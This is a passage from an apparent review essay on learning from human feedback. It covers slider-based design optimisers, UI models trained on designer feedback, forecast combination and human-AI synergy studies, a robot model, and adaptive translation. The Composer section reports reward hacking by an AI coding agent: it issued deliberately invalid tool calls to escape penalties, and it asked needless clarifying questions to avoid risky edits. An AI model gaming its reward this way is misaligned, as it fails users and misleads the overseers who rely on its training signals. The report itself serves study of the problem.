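*BO as Assistant* (Koyama and Goto, 2022) leaves the sliders to the designer and runs the optimiser in the background. The designer never has to score anything. If the designer drags the brightness slider too far to the right, then moves it back and lets go, the program records that the final position was better than both the starting position and the point where the slider turned back. It then shows three suggestions next to the current design. The designer can ignore them, blend one into the current design, or ask for three new ones. The program treats a request for new ones as feedback that the current design is better than all three.

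The program has to turn these comparisons into estimates of quality. If g is the unknown quality of each option, it assumes that the designer settles on option i with probability

exp(gᵢ) / Σ exp(gⱼ)

where Σ sums over all the options in the comparison. If the final position has a quality of 1 and the other two have 0, the probability is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1 + 1) = 0.58. The program looks for quality values that make the recorded choices likely while keeping similar settings similar in quality. With two options, this is the same assumption about preferences that DPO makes. Because it deals in probabilities, later choices can outweigh an occasional misleading one.

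Koyama and Goto considered treating every position the slider passed through as worse than the final one. But designers may let go near the best position rather than exactly on it, so an earlier position could be better. The extra points would also slow the calculation, since its running time grows with the cube of the number of points, and twice as many points would take about eight times as long.

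Slider movements, like other implicit feedback, can be misread. The method assumes a fixed taste, but a designer may drag a slider just to see what it does, or change their mind halfway through about the look they want. Koyama and Goto demonstrated the method on a photograph with 12 settings, a rusty metal surface with eight, and a shape with six that became a vase, a plate and a pen holder. They didn't run a user study. People probably feel more in charge of sliders they move themselves, but the demonstrations can't confirm this or show that the suggestions lead to better designs.

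Designers can spot a bad design without testing it, but an optimiser usually can't use that ability. *Cooperative Multi-Objective Bayesian Design Optimization* (2024) evaluated a tool that lets designers express such insights while the optimiser keeps searching. Designers explored more widely with the tool than they did alone. Compared with using an optimiser that took no input from them, they were far more engaged and reached designs of about the same quality more efficiently.

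Other tools let people guide the search differently. In *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024), the optimiser offers an expert several promising but distinct options in each round, on the assumption that people are better at choosing between options than at setting exact numbers. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) adds a language model, so that designers can tell the optimiser what they want and learn the reasons for its suggestions. These features would have suited the participant who wanted a smaller gap and the ten who wanted explanations.

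### What does expertise add?

If designers' knowledge matters, experts should get better results from an optimiser than novices do. Ou, Mayer and Butz (2023), in *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality*, expected this and thought experts would also be more satisfied. They recruited 60 people, 20 for each of three tasks: summarising a text, improving a photograph's colours, and simplifying a 3D model. In each round, the participant sorted four versions into categories from "Excellent" to "Terrible", or put them in an "I don't know" box. The optimiser used the ranking to produce four new versions, and the participant stopped when satisfied.

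Both expectations were wrong. Novices reached the same quality as experts in less time and fewer rounds, and were more satisfied. Ou and colleagues link this to *satisficing*, which means stopping at the first result that seems good enough. Experts were more inclined to keep looking for something better or different, even when the optimiser could do little more.

The quality may have been equal partly because the optimiser controlled only four or five settings in each task, which left little room for an expert's extra knowledge to help. Ou and colleagues suggest in their conference slides that even random feedback would lead to a good result, given unlimited time. On that view, expertise affects how long the search takes more than it affects the quality of the result.

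But the study could easily have missed a real difference. Each task had 20 participants split across three levels of expertise, so each group had only about seven people, and expertise was defined relative to the other participants. The researchers measured quality with formulas, such as how many words a summary shared with a reference text. An expert may have rejected a photograph for a fault that these formulas don't detect. The finding on satisfaction doesn't depend on the formulas, and it matters to developers who treat user satisfaction as evidence of good work, because a novice's early approval may only mean that the novice saw nothing wrong.

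### Giving reasons to a floor-plan assistant

*HI-TAM, a hybrid intelligence framework* (2024), by researchers at the software company Autodesk and Aarhus University, describes an assistant for office floor plans that collects the reasons for an architect's preferences, which rankings and slider movements don't explain. When the architect marks a room in a proposed plan as liked or disliked, a window lists possible reasons. The reason the architect chooses becomes an explicit goal, such as "meeting rooms are close to the lunch space" or "offices are on the south". The architect can revise these goals, for example when two conflict, before requesting a new set of plans.

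Each type of goal has a formula that gives a plan a value between 0 and 1, and the plan's overall score is the average of these values. A plan that scores 1, 0.8 and 0.3 on three goals gets 0.7. To draw a plan, the program puts the rooms in a random order and places them one at a time, each in the available spot that best satisfies the goals. It repeats this with different orders to produce several plans.

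This is a *greedy* search, because it makes the best choice at each step and never revises it. If it places a meeting room first, that room may take the only good spot for the lunch space. Trying several random orders reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers chose this method because it was quick enough for a live session of 10 to 20 minutes.

Although the paper uses the word "training," the process doesn't adjust a model's weights. The assistant accumulates a list of goals, which an architect can read and correct much more easily than a set of weights. But the list can contain only goals that the program's vocabulary can express. Architects whose reason wasn't among the options could choose "None of Them" and explain it aloud, but the program didn't use the explanation. It could place an office on the south side, but it couldn't represent a complaint that the plan felt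 cramped.

Eight architects tried the assistant for an hour each. The first architect called the opening plans "completely random" and gave only three goals. In the second round, the architect noticed that some offices had moved closer to the windows, as requested, and added many more goals. In the third, only small faults remained. The architect stopped in the fourth because the plans had hardly changed, and said, "It's getting there but never perfect." People may put more effort into feedback when they can see it working, and less when the plans stop improving.

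The questionnaires fit that account. Architects who felt more in control also trusted the assistant's plans more, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Those who rated the plans more highly were more willing to train the assistant, with a correlation of 0.88. But with only eight people, the true value behind the 0.76 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.95. The questionnaire also covered 12 topics, which makes 66 possible pairs, and about three pairs would look significant by chance even if no topics were related. The paper reports more than three, but people who like a tool tend to rate everything about it highly, so the correlations don't show that control produces trust.

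The researchers also introduced the assistant as a partner and told the architects that the aim was to train it rather than to produce the best plan. This probably made the architects more willing to train it, and the researchers then measured that willingness. The study had no group without this introduction and no comparison with plans that architects drew unaided.

In an earlier part of the project, 41 professionals at an industry conference said they preferred to work closely with AI in the early stages of a building, such as the first concept, and less closely during construction. Twenty-six of them also described how they would like to train an assistant. Sixteen wanted to give it the requirements for the finished design, and only ten mentioned interactive feedback. All 26 wanted it to learn from their past projects, which would take little extra effort because architects already have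 them.

### Twenty-one designers and one model

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, did change a model's weights. They had Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available language model for writing code, produce web pages from short descriptions. Twenty-one professional designers at Apple, with between two and over 30 years of experience, then gave feedback in four ways:

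- Ranking: choosing the better of two pages.
- Commenting: writing a list of criticisms.
- Sketching: drawing boxes or points on the page and attaching a comment to each.
- Revising: editing the page directly in design software.

Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each kind of feedback. Together they produced 1,063 rankings but only 64 revisions, which took almost three and a half minutes each. Ranking was the fastest kind of feedback but also the least like their job. Designers estimated that they normally spent 9% of their working time ranking and a third revising.

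The researchers turned all the feedback into preference pairs. A ranking was already a pair, and a revision supplied the page before and after the designer's changes. For comments, a language model rewrote the page to follow the designer's criticisms, and the researchers treated the new version as the better one. They handled sketches the same way, but also gave the model the code underneath each box so that it could identify which text to enlarge when a designer wrote "make this text larger". Comments without a box were often more general, such as a complaint about the page's "information hierarchy", and harder to act on.

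Six members of the research team then chose the better page from each pair in a sample, without knowing which one the designer had preferred. The third column below shows how often they agreed with the designer.

| Feedback | Number collected | Agreement | Agreements minus disagreements | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | −17 | Worst of the six tested |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | +22 | No better |
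| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | +49 | Best of the six tested |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | +33 | Better |

Designers agreed on rankings no more often than chance would predict. A filter had already removed the worst pages, so designers often had to choose between two mediocre ones with different faults. Wu and colleagues argue that revisions avoid this problem because they let designers differ without contradicting each other. If the total price on a checkout page is hard to spot, one designer may colour it and another may move it to an empty area. Both versions improve on the original, and a model can learn from both.

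Agreement isn't a perfect measure of quality, though. An edited page may differ from the original in an obvious way, which makes the pair easier to judge than two unedited pages.

### Why sketches beat revisions

Revisions had the highest agreement, but sketches produced the best model. Wu and colleagues argue that sketches made up for their lower quality because there were almost three times as many of them as revisions. A rough calculation supports this. If the agreement rates hold for all the data, about 115 of the 181 sketches point in the direction the researchers would have chosen and 66 point the other way, a surplus of 49. For revisions, the surplus is 33 because there are fewer of them. The fourth column of the table puts the four kinds of feedback in the same order as the trained models. That may be partly luck, since the calculation treats the researchers' choices as correct and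 every pair as equally informative.

Unlike the marked words in the experiment on video descriptions, a sketch also includes a comment on what to change.

The training itself had two stages. Wu and colleagues first trained a reward model to score screenshots of pages. If s⁺ is its score for the preferred page and s⁻ its score for the other, the standard loss for this kind of training is

loss = max{0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻)}

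where m is the margin by which the preferred page should win. With a margin of 0.5 and scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the scores further apart. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the loss is zero. (The paper prints the two scores with their signs reversed, which would train the model to favour the worse page.)

In the second stage, the code-writing model produced about 400,000 new pages, and the reward model scored them. For each description, the researchers paired the top-scoring page with a random one and trained the code-writing model to favour the higher-scoring page. This allowed 181 annotated pages to influence such a large model, but it also means that any errors in the reward model's scoring of designs would spread to the whole training set.

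The reward model began as UIClip, an existing model that scores page designs, and was trained further, partly on pairs that UIClip had labelled. Training the code-writing model with UIClip alone, without the designers' feedback, improved its pages. The version that added more than a thousand rankings by designers did worse than the untrained model, so the rankings appear to have cancelled out that improvement.

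The same six researchers judged the results by comparing pages from two models at a time, without knowing which model had made each page. They made 405 comparisons, or about 27 for each pair of models, so the ranking of models that performed similarly is uncertain. They were also judging their own project's work, and blinding only partly reduces the risk of bias. The designers who had supplied the feedback didn't take part, so the study can't show whether they would have liked the trained model's pages or felt that their advice had shaped those pages.

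Wu and colleagues then used the reward model from the sketches to train two other models, and both improved. The judges preferred pages made by one of them, a version of Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion weights, to those made by OpenAI's GPT-5, then a leading model. Several generations of models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence of how small, specially trained models would compare with the best general ones now. The poor result for comments may also be out of date, because it depended on how well a language model could act on vague advice, and Wu and colleagues expected stronger models to do this better.

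In the same test, Qwen3-Coder without any designer feedback clearly beat the older Qwen2.5-Coder that had learned from the sketches, although the two were about the same size. Moving to a newer model had improved the pages more than the designers' feedback had. The feedback still helped the newer model, but a company that collects it has to train each new model on it and check that it still makes a difference. The designers' feedback and the final scores were both based on still images of single pages, so neither covered whether a menu opened or a login worked.

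## Do systems do better when people supply input than when they make the final call?

A shop manager and a forecasting model can predict next week's sales together in two ways. The manager can look at the model's forecast and set the final number, or can give an estimate that a program combines with the model's. The second way takes the final decision away from the manager, so a firm would want it to produce better forecasts.

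### When a worse forecaster still helps

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and the manager's have one of 14, and neither forecaster tends to be too high or too low. A program gives the manager's estimate a weight of w and the model's a weight of 1 − w. The variance of the combined error (the square of its standard deviation) is then

(14w)² + (10(1 − w))² + 2r × 14w × 10(1 − w)

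where r is the correlation between the two sets of errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The weight that makes the variance smallest is

w = (100 − 140r) / (296 − 280r)

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the manager | Error with the best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 8.1 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 9.2 | 9.7 |
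| 0.7 | 2% | 10.0 | 11.1 |

If the manager's and the model's errors are unrelated, combining their forecasts cuts the error from 10 to 8.1, even though the manager is the worse forecaster. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the gain disappears, and giving both forecasts equal weight would be worse than ignoring the manager. A correlation that high is plausible when both forecasts start from last year's sales. The manager's estimate is useful when it reflects information the model lacks, such as an upcoming closure of the road outside the shop.

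The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a manager's input to improve on it. If the model's error falls to 5 while the manager's stays at 14, the best combination of the two lowers the error only to 4.7 when their errors are uncorrelated, and the gain disappears once the correlation reaches 0.36 (5 divided by 14).

A firm can check whether its managers know anything the model doesn't by comparing weeks for which the model made the same forecast. If sales were no higher in the weeks when the manager expected more, the manager's estimates add nothing for weeks of that kind.

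A manager with the final say could follow the model in ordinary weeks and overrule it only when the road is closed. This could beat any fixed weighted average, but it depends on whether managers limit their overrides this way in practice.

### How final judges perform

On average, systems don't do better when people supply input than when they make the final call. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments reported in 74 papers. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

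The researchers used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI beat people alone by 0.64, but they fell 0.23 short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score about six points higher than people alone and about two points lower than the better of people alone or AI alone.

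The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, where the average was −0.27. The average was +0.19 for tasks in which people created something, such as text or an image. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves a lot of routine filling-in that AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

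Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Two tasks from the review that used the same interface and equally accurate AI illustrate this.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | At least one right, if errors were unrelated |
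|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column gives the accuracy that a judge who always knew which answer to believe could reach, calculated from the two accuracies (for the birds, 1 − 0.27 × 0.19). People came within five points of that with the birds but fell 19 points short with the hotel reviews, where they would have done better to accept every answer the AI gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are poor at a task are also poor at telling when the AI is wrong about it.

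Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is much less certain because only 171 of the results measured the AI alone. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Still, the pattern was the same as in the earlier experiments, and the estimated shortfall was no smaller.

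More specialised studies had similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that people working with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. The combination produced better medical documentation, but about 26% to 36% of it contained factual errors. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026) studied researchers checking whether social science findings could be reproduced. AI assistance brought no measurable advantage, and teams that had it detected fewer major errors.

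### Could judges learn to do better?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They re-examined the 74 papers behind it and found that a typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were right. Those conditions make it hard to learn when to trust an AI.

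In ten of the 74 papers, some participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people using AI did slightly better than whichever of the two did better alone (+0.12). Without it, they did worse (−0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is tentative. The gap was larger where the AI also explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People may find the explanations persuasive until they have seen a few turn out to be wrong.

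But the +0.30 comes from only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied the feedback, so the studies that offered feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues describe the finding as correlational. It still suggests that an office should tell its reviewers how their past decisions turned out, which takes few resources and is useful for other reasons too.

None of this evidence shows that the same people would have done better by supplying input. Nearly all the experiments had people make the final call with AI help, and compared the results with those of people alone and AI alone, not with those of systems that used people's input. The baseline is also high, because a firm can choose the better of its staff and its model only if it knows in advance which is better.

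### The trouble with a constant compromise

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, suggests one explanation for the losses: people who can override an algorithm tend to average its prediction with their own, giving it the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't.

Suppose the shop's model forecasts 100 loaves in each of two weeks, and the manager always averages the forecast with their own guess. In the first week, an ordinary one, the manager guesses 120 and the shop sells 100, as the model forecast, so the average of 110 is off by 10. In the second week, a street fair that the model has no data on brings in more customers. The manager correctly guesses 160, but the average of 130 is off by 30. The manager would have done better to use the model's forecast in the first week and their own guess in the second.

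The weight can also depend on things unrelated to accuracy. In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) report that after poor performance, managers adjust a forecast more when they believe it comes from AI than when they believe it comes from a traditional method, even if the two have identical records. A program that computes the weights from past errors would give both forecasts the same weight.

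Judges who see the model's answer first may also stay close to it, which makes their errors more like the model's. The table of correlations shows how quickly their opinions lose value as this happens. A program can avoid the problem by collecting people's estimates before it shows them the model's answer.

### Human judgement as an ingredient

Researchers in business forecasting have treated managers' opinions as data for decades. *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990) combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business settings, and in all five the combination beat both the manager and the model. On average, it raised R² (the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for) by 0.09, or 16%, over the better single forecast.

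Their title also recommends equal weights, "50% Model + 50% Manager". An even split is unlikely to do badly when the two forecasters are about equally good and know different things, as was probably true of a 1990 database model and an experienced manager. The advice is riskier now. In the earlier example, an even split was worse than the model alone at a correlation of 0.7. With a model error of 5, the split would have an error of 7.4 even if the two forecasters' errors were unrelated.

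Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result in medicine, from over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, and so did adding a person to a group of models. Berger and colleagues say that such gains are well documented when independent human and AI judgements are combined statistically. Results are mixed when people interact with the AI's output.

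The wording of the question can matter as well. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared two ways of asking for a human opinion that an algorithm will then use:

- A direct forecast: "How many loaves will we sell?"
- A private information adjustment: "How much should the algorithm change its forecast because of things you know and it doesn't?"

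To answer the direct question, the manager has to weigh past sales, the season and the price, which the algorithm already does more consistently. Any mistakes the manager makes in weighing them get mixed in with the useful information about the street fair.

Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Let events known only to the manager move sales with a standard deviation of 10 loaves. The manager judges their effect with a random error of 5, and also makes a random error of 12 when working through the data that the algorithm has. If the algorithm has no human input, its error from these events is 10. With a direct forecast, it can subtract the part it already knows, but what remains contains both of the manager's errors, which together have a standard deviation of √(5² + 12²) = 13. If the algorithm gives this signal its best weight, the error that is left is

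10 × 13 / √(10² + 13²) = 7.9

With the adjustment question, the manager's answer contains only the error of 5, so the same formula gives 10 × 5 / √(10² + 5²) = 4.5. The algorithm therefore produces a much better forecast with the same manager's input, and the manager does less work.

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proved that the advantage grows as people use the public data less consistently, shrinks as they use their private information less consistently, and disappears for people who make no random errors. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions. The method relies on people knowing what the algorithm already takes into account. A manager who wrongly thinks it ignores school holidays will add the holiday effect a second time.

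*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of these roles in this literature. It uses a laboratory experiment and a field study to test several ways of using the same kind of human judgement. People can adjust the finished forecast, or a program can average the human and model forecasts or feed the human forecast into the model as an extra variable. The paper's own method, Human-Guided Learning, repeatedly reweights human judgement and model predictions while it trains the model. It was more accurate than letting people adjust the forecast at the end, which supports having people supply input rather than make the final call. But it was also more accurate than the simple average and the extra variable, so the result also depends on how the program uses people's input.

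Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, ran a field experiment in retail and found that human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts in fairly predictable conditions and was least likely to help with short-range forecasts of very uncertain demand. One possible reason is that planners may know about next season's promotion long before it shows up in any data, whereas a sudden jump in yesterday's sales is mostly noise that they are tempted to react to.

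### Composer's five-hour cycle

Those studies concern the answer to the current case. In a learning loop, the same feedback should also improve the model for later cases. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is one of the few commercial products with published figures for this.

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues explained that Composer's five-hour rounds keep the feedback on-policy or nearly on-policy. They wanted real users because a simulated programmer never behaves quite like a real one, whereas a computer is much easier to simulate accurately. The feedback is noisy, though, and each update needs a large batch of data to show any progress.

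They tested the result by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 at the same time:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are small improvements. If the changes are relative and 100 in every 1,000 users complained before, about 97 would complain afterwards. Small gains could add up over many cycles, but Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or the number of updates behind the figures. The measures are also close to users' responses to the edits, which the training rewards, so an improvement in them is weaker evidence of better code than, say, a fall in bugs found a month later.

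Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases.

Composer issues commands called tool calls, for example to read a file or run a program. The team originally threw out any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to avoid a negative reward by deliberately issuing an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt earns 2p − 1 on average, so an invalid call is the better choice whenever p is less than a half. Training never had to reward invalid calls directly, because each penalty for an honest failure made honest attempts less probable and the alternatives, including invalid calls, more probable. The team fixed this by keeping the invalid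 calls in the data and counting them as failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team couldn't penalise all questions, since a question is sometimes the right response. But nothing in the reward made a further question worse than an edit, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this while monitoring Composer and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate.

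That second hack makes the figures in the table harder to interpret, because an agent that edits only when it is confident will see a larger share of its edits survive. A rise in that share therefore means little unless the editing rate holds steady. Cursor's Tab model could also choose to show nothing, which earned it zero reward, but its developers had chosen the point at which doing so became worthwhile.

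Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation, and that every hack is in effect a bug report. They are partly right, because a user with a broken program will complain, while a benchmark records a higher score for a model that cheats. In both of these cases, however, the reward didn't reflect the user's complaint, or at least didn't give it enough weight. The team found the needless questions by watching the editing rate, which was not part of the reward.

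Composer's users also make the final call on their own code in both the old and new versions. The test therefore shows that recording their reactions adds something to their decisions, but not what would happen if they stopped making those decisions.

### A robot and its operators

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, went further in limiting people to supplying information. Its model takes in camera images and a written instruction and controls a pair of robot arms. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6* how they improved the model with three kinds of data from people. Operators demonstrated each task, took over by remote control when the robot went wrong (a form of DAgger), and labelled each attempt as a success or failure. The robot also practised without help during the attempt.

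A success label at the end of a ten-minute task doesn't show which movements were good. The team therefore trained a second model to predict how many steps remain until the task is finished. The *advantage* of a stretch of movement is

predicted steps left before − steps taken − predicted steps left after

If the prediction is 300 steps, and 50 steps later it has risen to 400, the advantage is 300 − 50 − 400 = −150, so something went wrong. If it has fallen to 230, the advantage is +20. The training program tags a movement "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold and "negative" otherwise, and the model learns to produce movements that match the tag it is given. When the robot is put to work, it is always given the "positive" tag.

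Operators' corrections get a positive tag whatever the prediction, on the assumption that experts always correct well. Physical Intelligence's shorter account, *π∗0.6* (2025), explains why this assumption isn't quite true. An operator has to spot the right moment to step in and then do the task well. The robot may struggle to fit a coffee holder into an espresso machine because it picked the holder up at a bad angle. Correcting the fitting then comes too late to teach a better grip. Amin and colleagues add that taking over disrupts the task and does little to teach speed.

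The robot made espresso and folded varied laundry successfully more than twice as many times per hour as a version that had learned the tasks from demonstrations, and its failure rate was about half as high. It made espresso for 13 hours in a row. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator ready to step in. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

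How much of this came from the corrections is unclear, because the team didn't train a box-folding robot without them, and other tasks improved with none. Two rounds of practice without corrections raised output by 50% in folding T-shirts and shorts. In a stricter test that required the collar to face up, the robot reached 97% success, also without corrections. People still supplied the success labels in these tests, which is a simpler form of human feedback. Labels alone may be a better use of people's time where a task is easy to judge and safe to fail, since supervising 720 box attempts of up to ten minutes each could take an operator 120 hours.

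### Translators who teach as they edit

In adaptive machine translation, the software suggests a translation, the translator fixes or approves it, and the software learns from the result before it suggests more. Machine Translate's *Adaptive machine translation* dates the first commercial feature of this kind to 2014, when the company ModernMT launched it, and lists four more by 2022.

In *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2018) tested this with 29 translation students, who edited English-to-German machine translations of patent summaries. Two students edited each document, one with a system that updated after every sentence and the other with one that never changed.

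| Measure | Fixed system | Change with the learning system | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits per 100 words | 35.5 | −5.0 | Yes |
| Keystrokes and clicks per sentence | 73 | −12 | Yes |
| Time per character | 0.81 s | −0.03 s | No |

The students typed less, but they didn't clearly work faster. Perhaps reading and thinking took up most of the time, as they seem to when translators work with highlighted errors. By the fifth day, practice had made the students 0.24 seconds per character faster than on the first, about eight times the estimated gain from the learning system.

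The number of edits also slightly overstates the system's improvement. It compares the machine's text with the student's own final version, so a more lenient student makes the system look better. Karimova and colleagues also compared the machine's text with the published translations of the same patents. It had moved closer to those too, though by less, so the system really had learned. The students' final texts were not clearly closer to the published translations.

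A smaller study of professionals found a larger benefit, though on thin evidence. In *Incremental Adaptation of NMT for Professional Post-editors* (2019), Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues had three translators each edit two documents about medical equipment, one with a learning system and one with a fixed system. For one document, the average time per sentence was 30.4 seconds with the learning system and 37.9 with the fixed one. For the other, the times were almost the same (45.1 and 45.8). But the 7.5-second difference compares one translator who used the learning system with two who used the fixed one and may just have been slower.

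The translators' comments are more convincing. All three correctly identified the learning system without being told which one it was. They noticed that after they corrected a product name or grammatical structure, the system usually got it right in the next sentence, so most of the changes left to make were stylistic. They also noticed that it occasionally mistranslated a technical term it had previously got right.

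Both studies used small networks far weaker than current models, so their percentages are out of date. *CHORUS* (2026), which reviews newer systems, describes a wider range of signals, including accepted and rejected suggestions and labelled errors. It argues that systems should also account for the effort and commitment behind a piece of feedback. A translator who spends two minutes on a sentence is probably more committed to the result than one who approves it in a second.

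### What a fair test would need

In the translation studies and the Composer test, users had the final say in both conditions, and only the system's learning differed. In the virtual-reality design experiment, the users' role changed, but so did the people and the amount of practice. To find out which role works better, researchers would have to give the same people the same kind of cases and change only their role.

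An office could run such a test on old invoices whose correct treatment it already knows:

1. Divide the invoices at random into two sets for each accountant.
2. For one set, show the accountant the model's answer and let the accountant decide.
3. For the other set, show the same answer and ask the accountant for a judgement, then let a program make the decision, with weights worked out on separate invoices.
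4. Have half the accountants start with each role, so that practice favours neither.
5. Allow the same time per invoice in both roles, and tell the accountants equally often how past cases turned out.

Step 3 shows the model's answer because hiding it would change two things at once. An office that wants to know whether independent judgements are more useful could add a third set of invoices with the answer hidden. To measure the longer-term benefit, it could then train a separate copy of the model on each role's records and test both copies on new invoices without an accountant.

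The test would need about 2,600 invoices in each role to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%, assuming the invoices are independent. This may be one reason such tests are rare.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that comparing average scores with and without AI can't explain where a gain comes from. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of each question together. With a record of every case, the office could see whether accountants in one role did better on the hard invoices or made fewer mistakes on the easy ones.

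The team experiment on reproducing social science research, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, comes close to testing this in some respects. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked with no AI, with AI assistance, or with the AI in the lead. Teams did worse when the AI led. So accuracy can fall when control goes to whichever is worse at the task, the people or the machine. But the experiment didn't test a program that weighs people's judgements by their past accuracy, which is different from an AI that leads a team.

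## Does giving feedback give people control?

A person who corrects a machine-learning system may gain control over four different things. Take the user who changed "Hey" to "Dear Ms Okafor" in an email that an assistant had drafted:

- This output: the client gets an email with the right greeting.
- Future outputs for the same user: the assistant greets the next client formally.
- The model for everyone: other people's drafts become more formal too.
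- What counts as good: the user decides that training should reward formality, and how much it should matter compared with, say, brevity.

A user who edits a model's draft of an email can control the greeting in that email. The edit affects the user's later emails only if the product saves a note or retrains on it. A single user has very little influence on a shared model. For example, a programmer who triggers 1,000 of the 400 million daily requests to Cursor's Tab model accounts for one in 400,000 of them.

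Users almost never choose what counts as good, because the developer writes the reward. In the simplified version of Cursor's scheme, showing a suggestion earns a positive reward on average if programmers would accept it more than 25% of the time. A programmer who hates interruptions might prefer a threshold of 50%, but can't express that by accepting or rejecting suggestions. Rejections provide evidence about how often people accept suggestions, but they don't change the threshold. Cursor's engineers changed Composer's reward when it began asking needless questions, but the engineers decided what the problem was and how to fix it.

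### A forecast that people may adjust

Feeling in control is different from having it, and a very small amount of real control can make people more willing to use a model. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student, with a bonus for accurate predictions. Participants could use a statistical model instead of their own judgement, and they knew its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

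In the first experiment, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. A second experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
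|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

The three adjustable versions were about equally popular. Yet adjustments limited to two percentiles could have cut the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5, even if every one had gone in the right direction.

In a third experiment, the researchers assigned 818 people to a method for ten forecasts, told them how they had done, and let them choose a method for ten more. Those who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied, and 30% of them chose to use it without adjustments for the second ten, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust it. But the adjustments didn't make the forecasts more accurate. In the first ten, people who could change the model's numbers freely did worse than the model alone, and those who could change them by at most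 ten percentiles did about as well as the model. The option to adjust helped because it made people more willing to use the model instead of their own less accurate guesses.

An employer could use this finding to get staff to accept a model while giving them almost no say. Limiting staff to such small changes would also be a poor choice where they have information the model lacks. The participants saw only the nine facts the model used, whereas a shop manager who knows about a street fair may need to change the forecast by far more than two points.

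### Correcting a face detector

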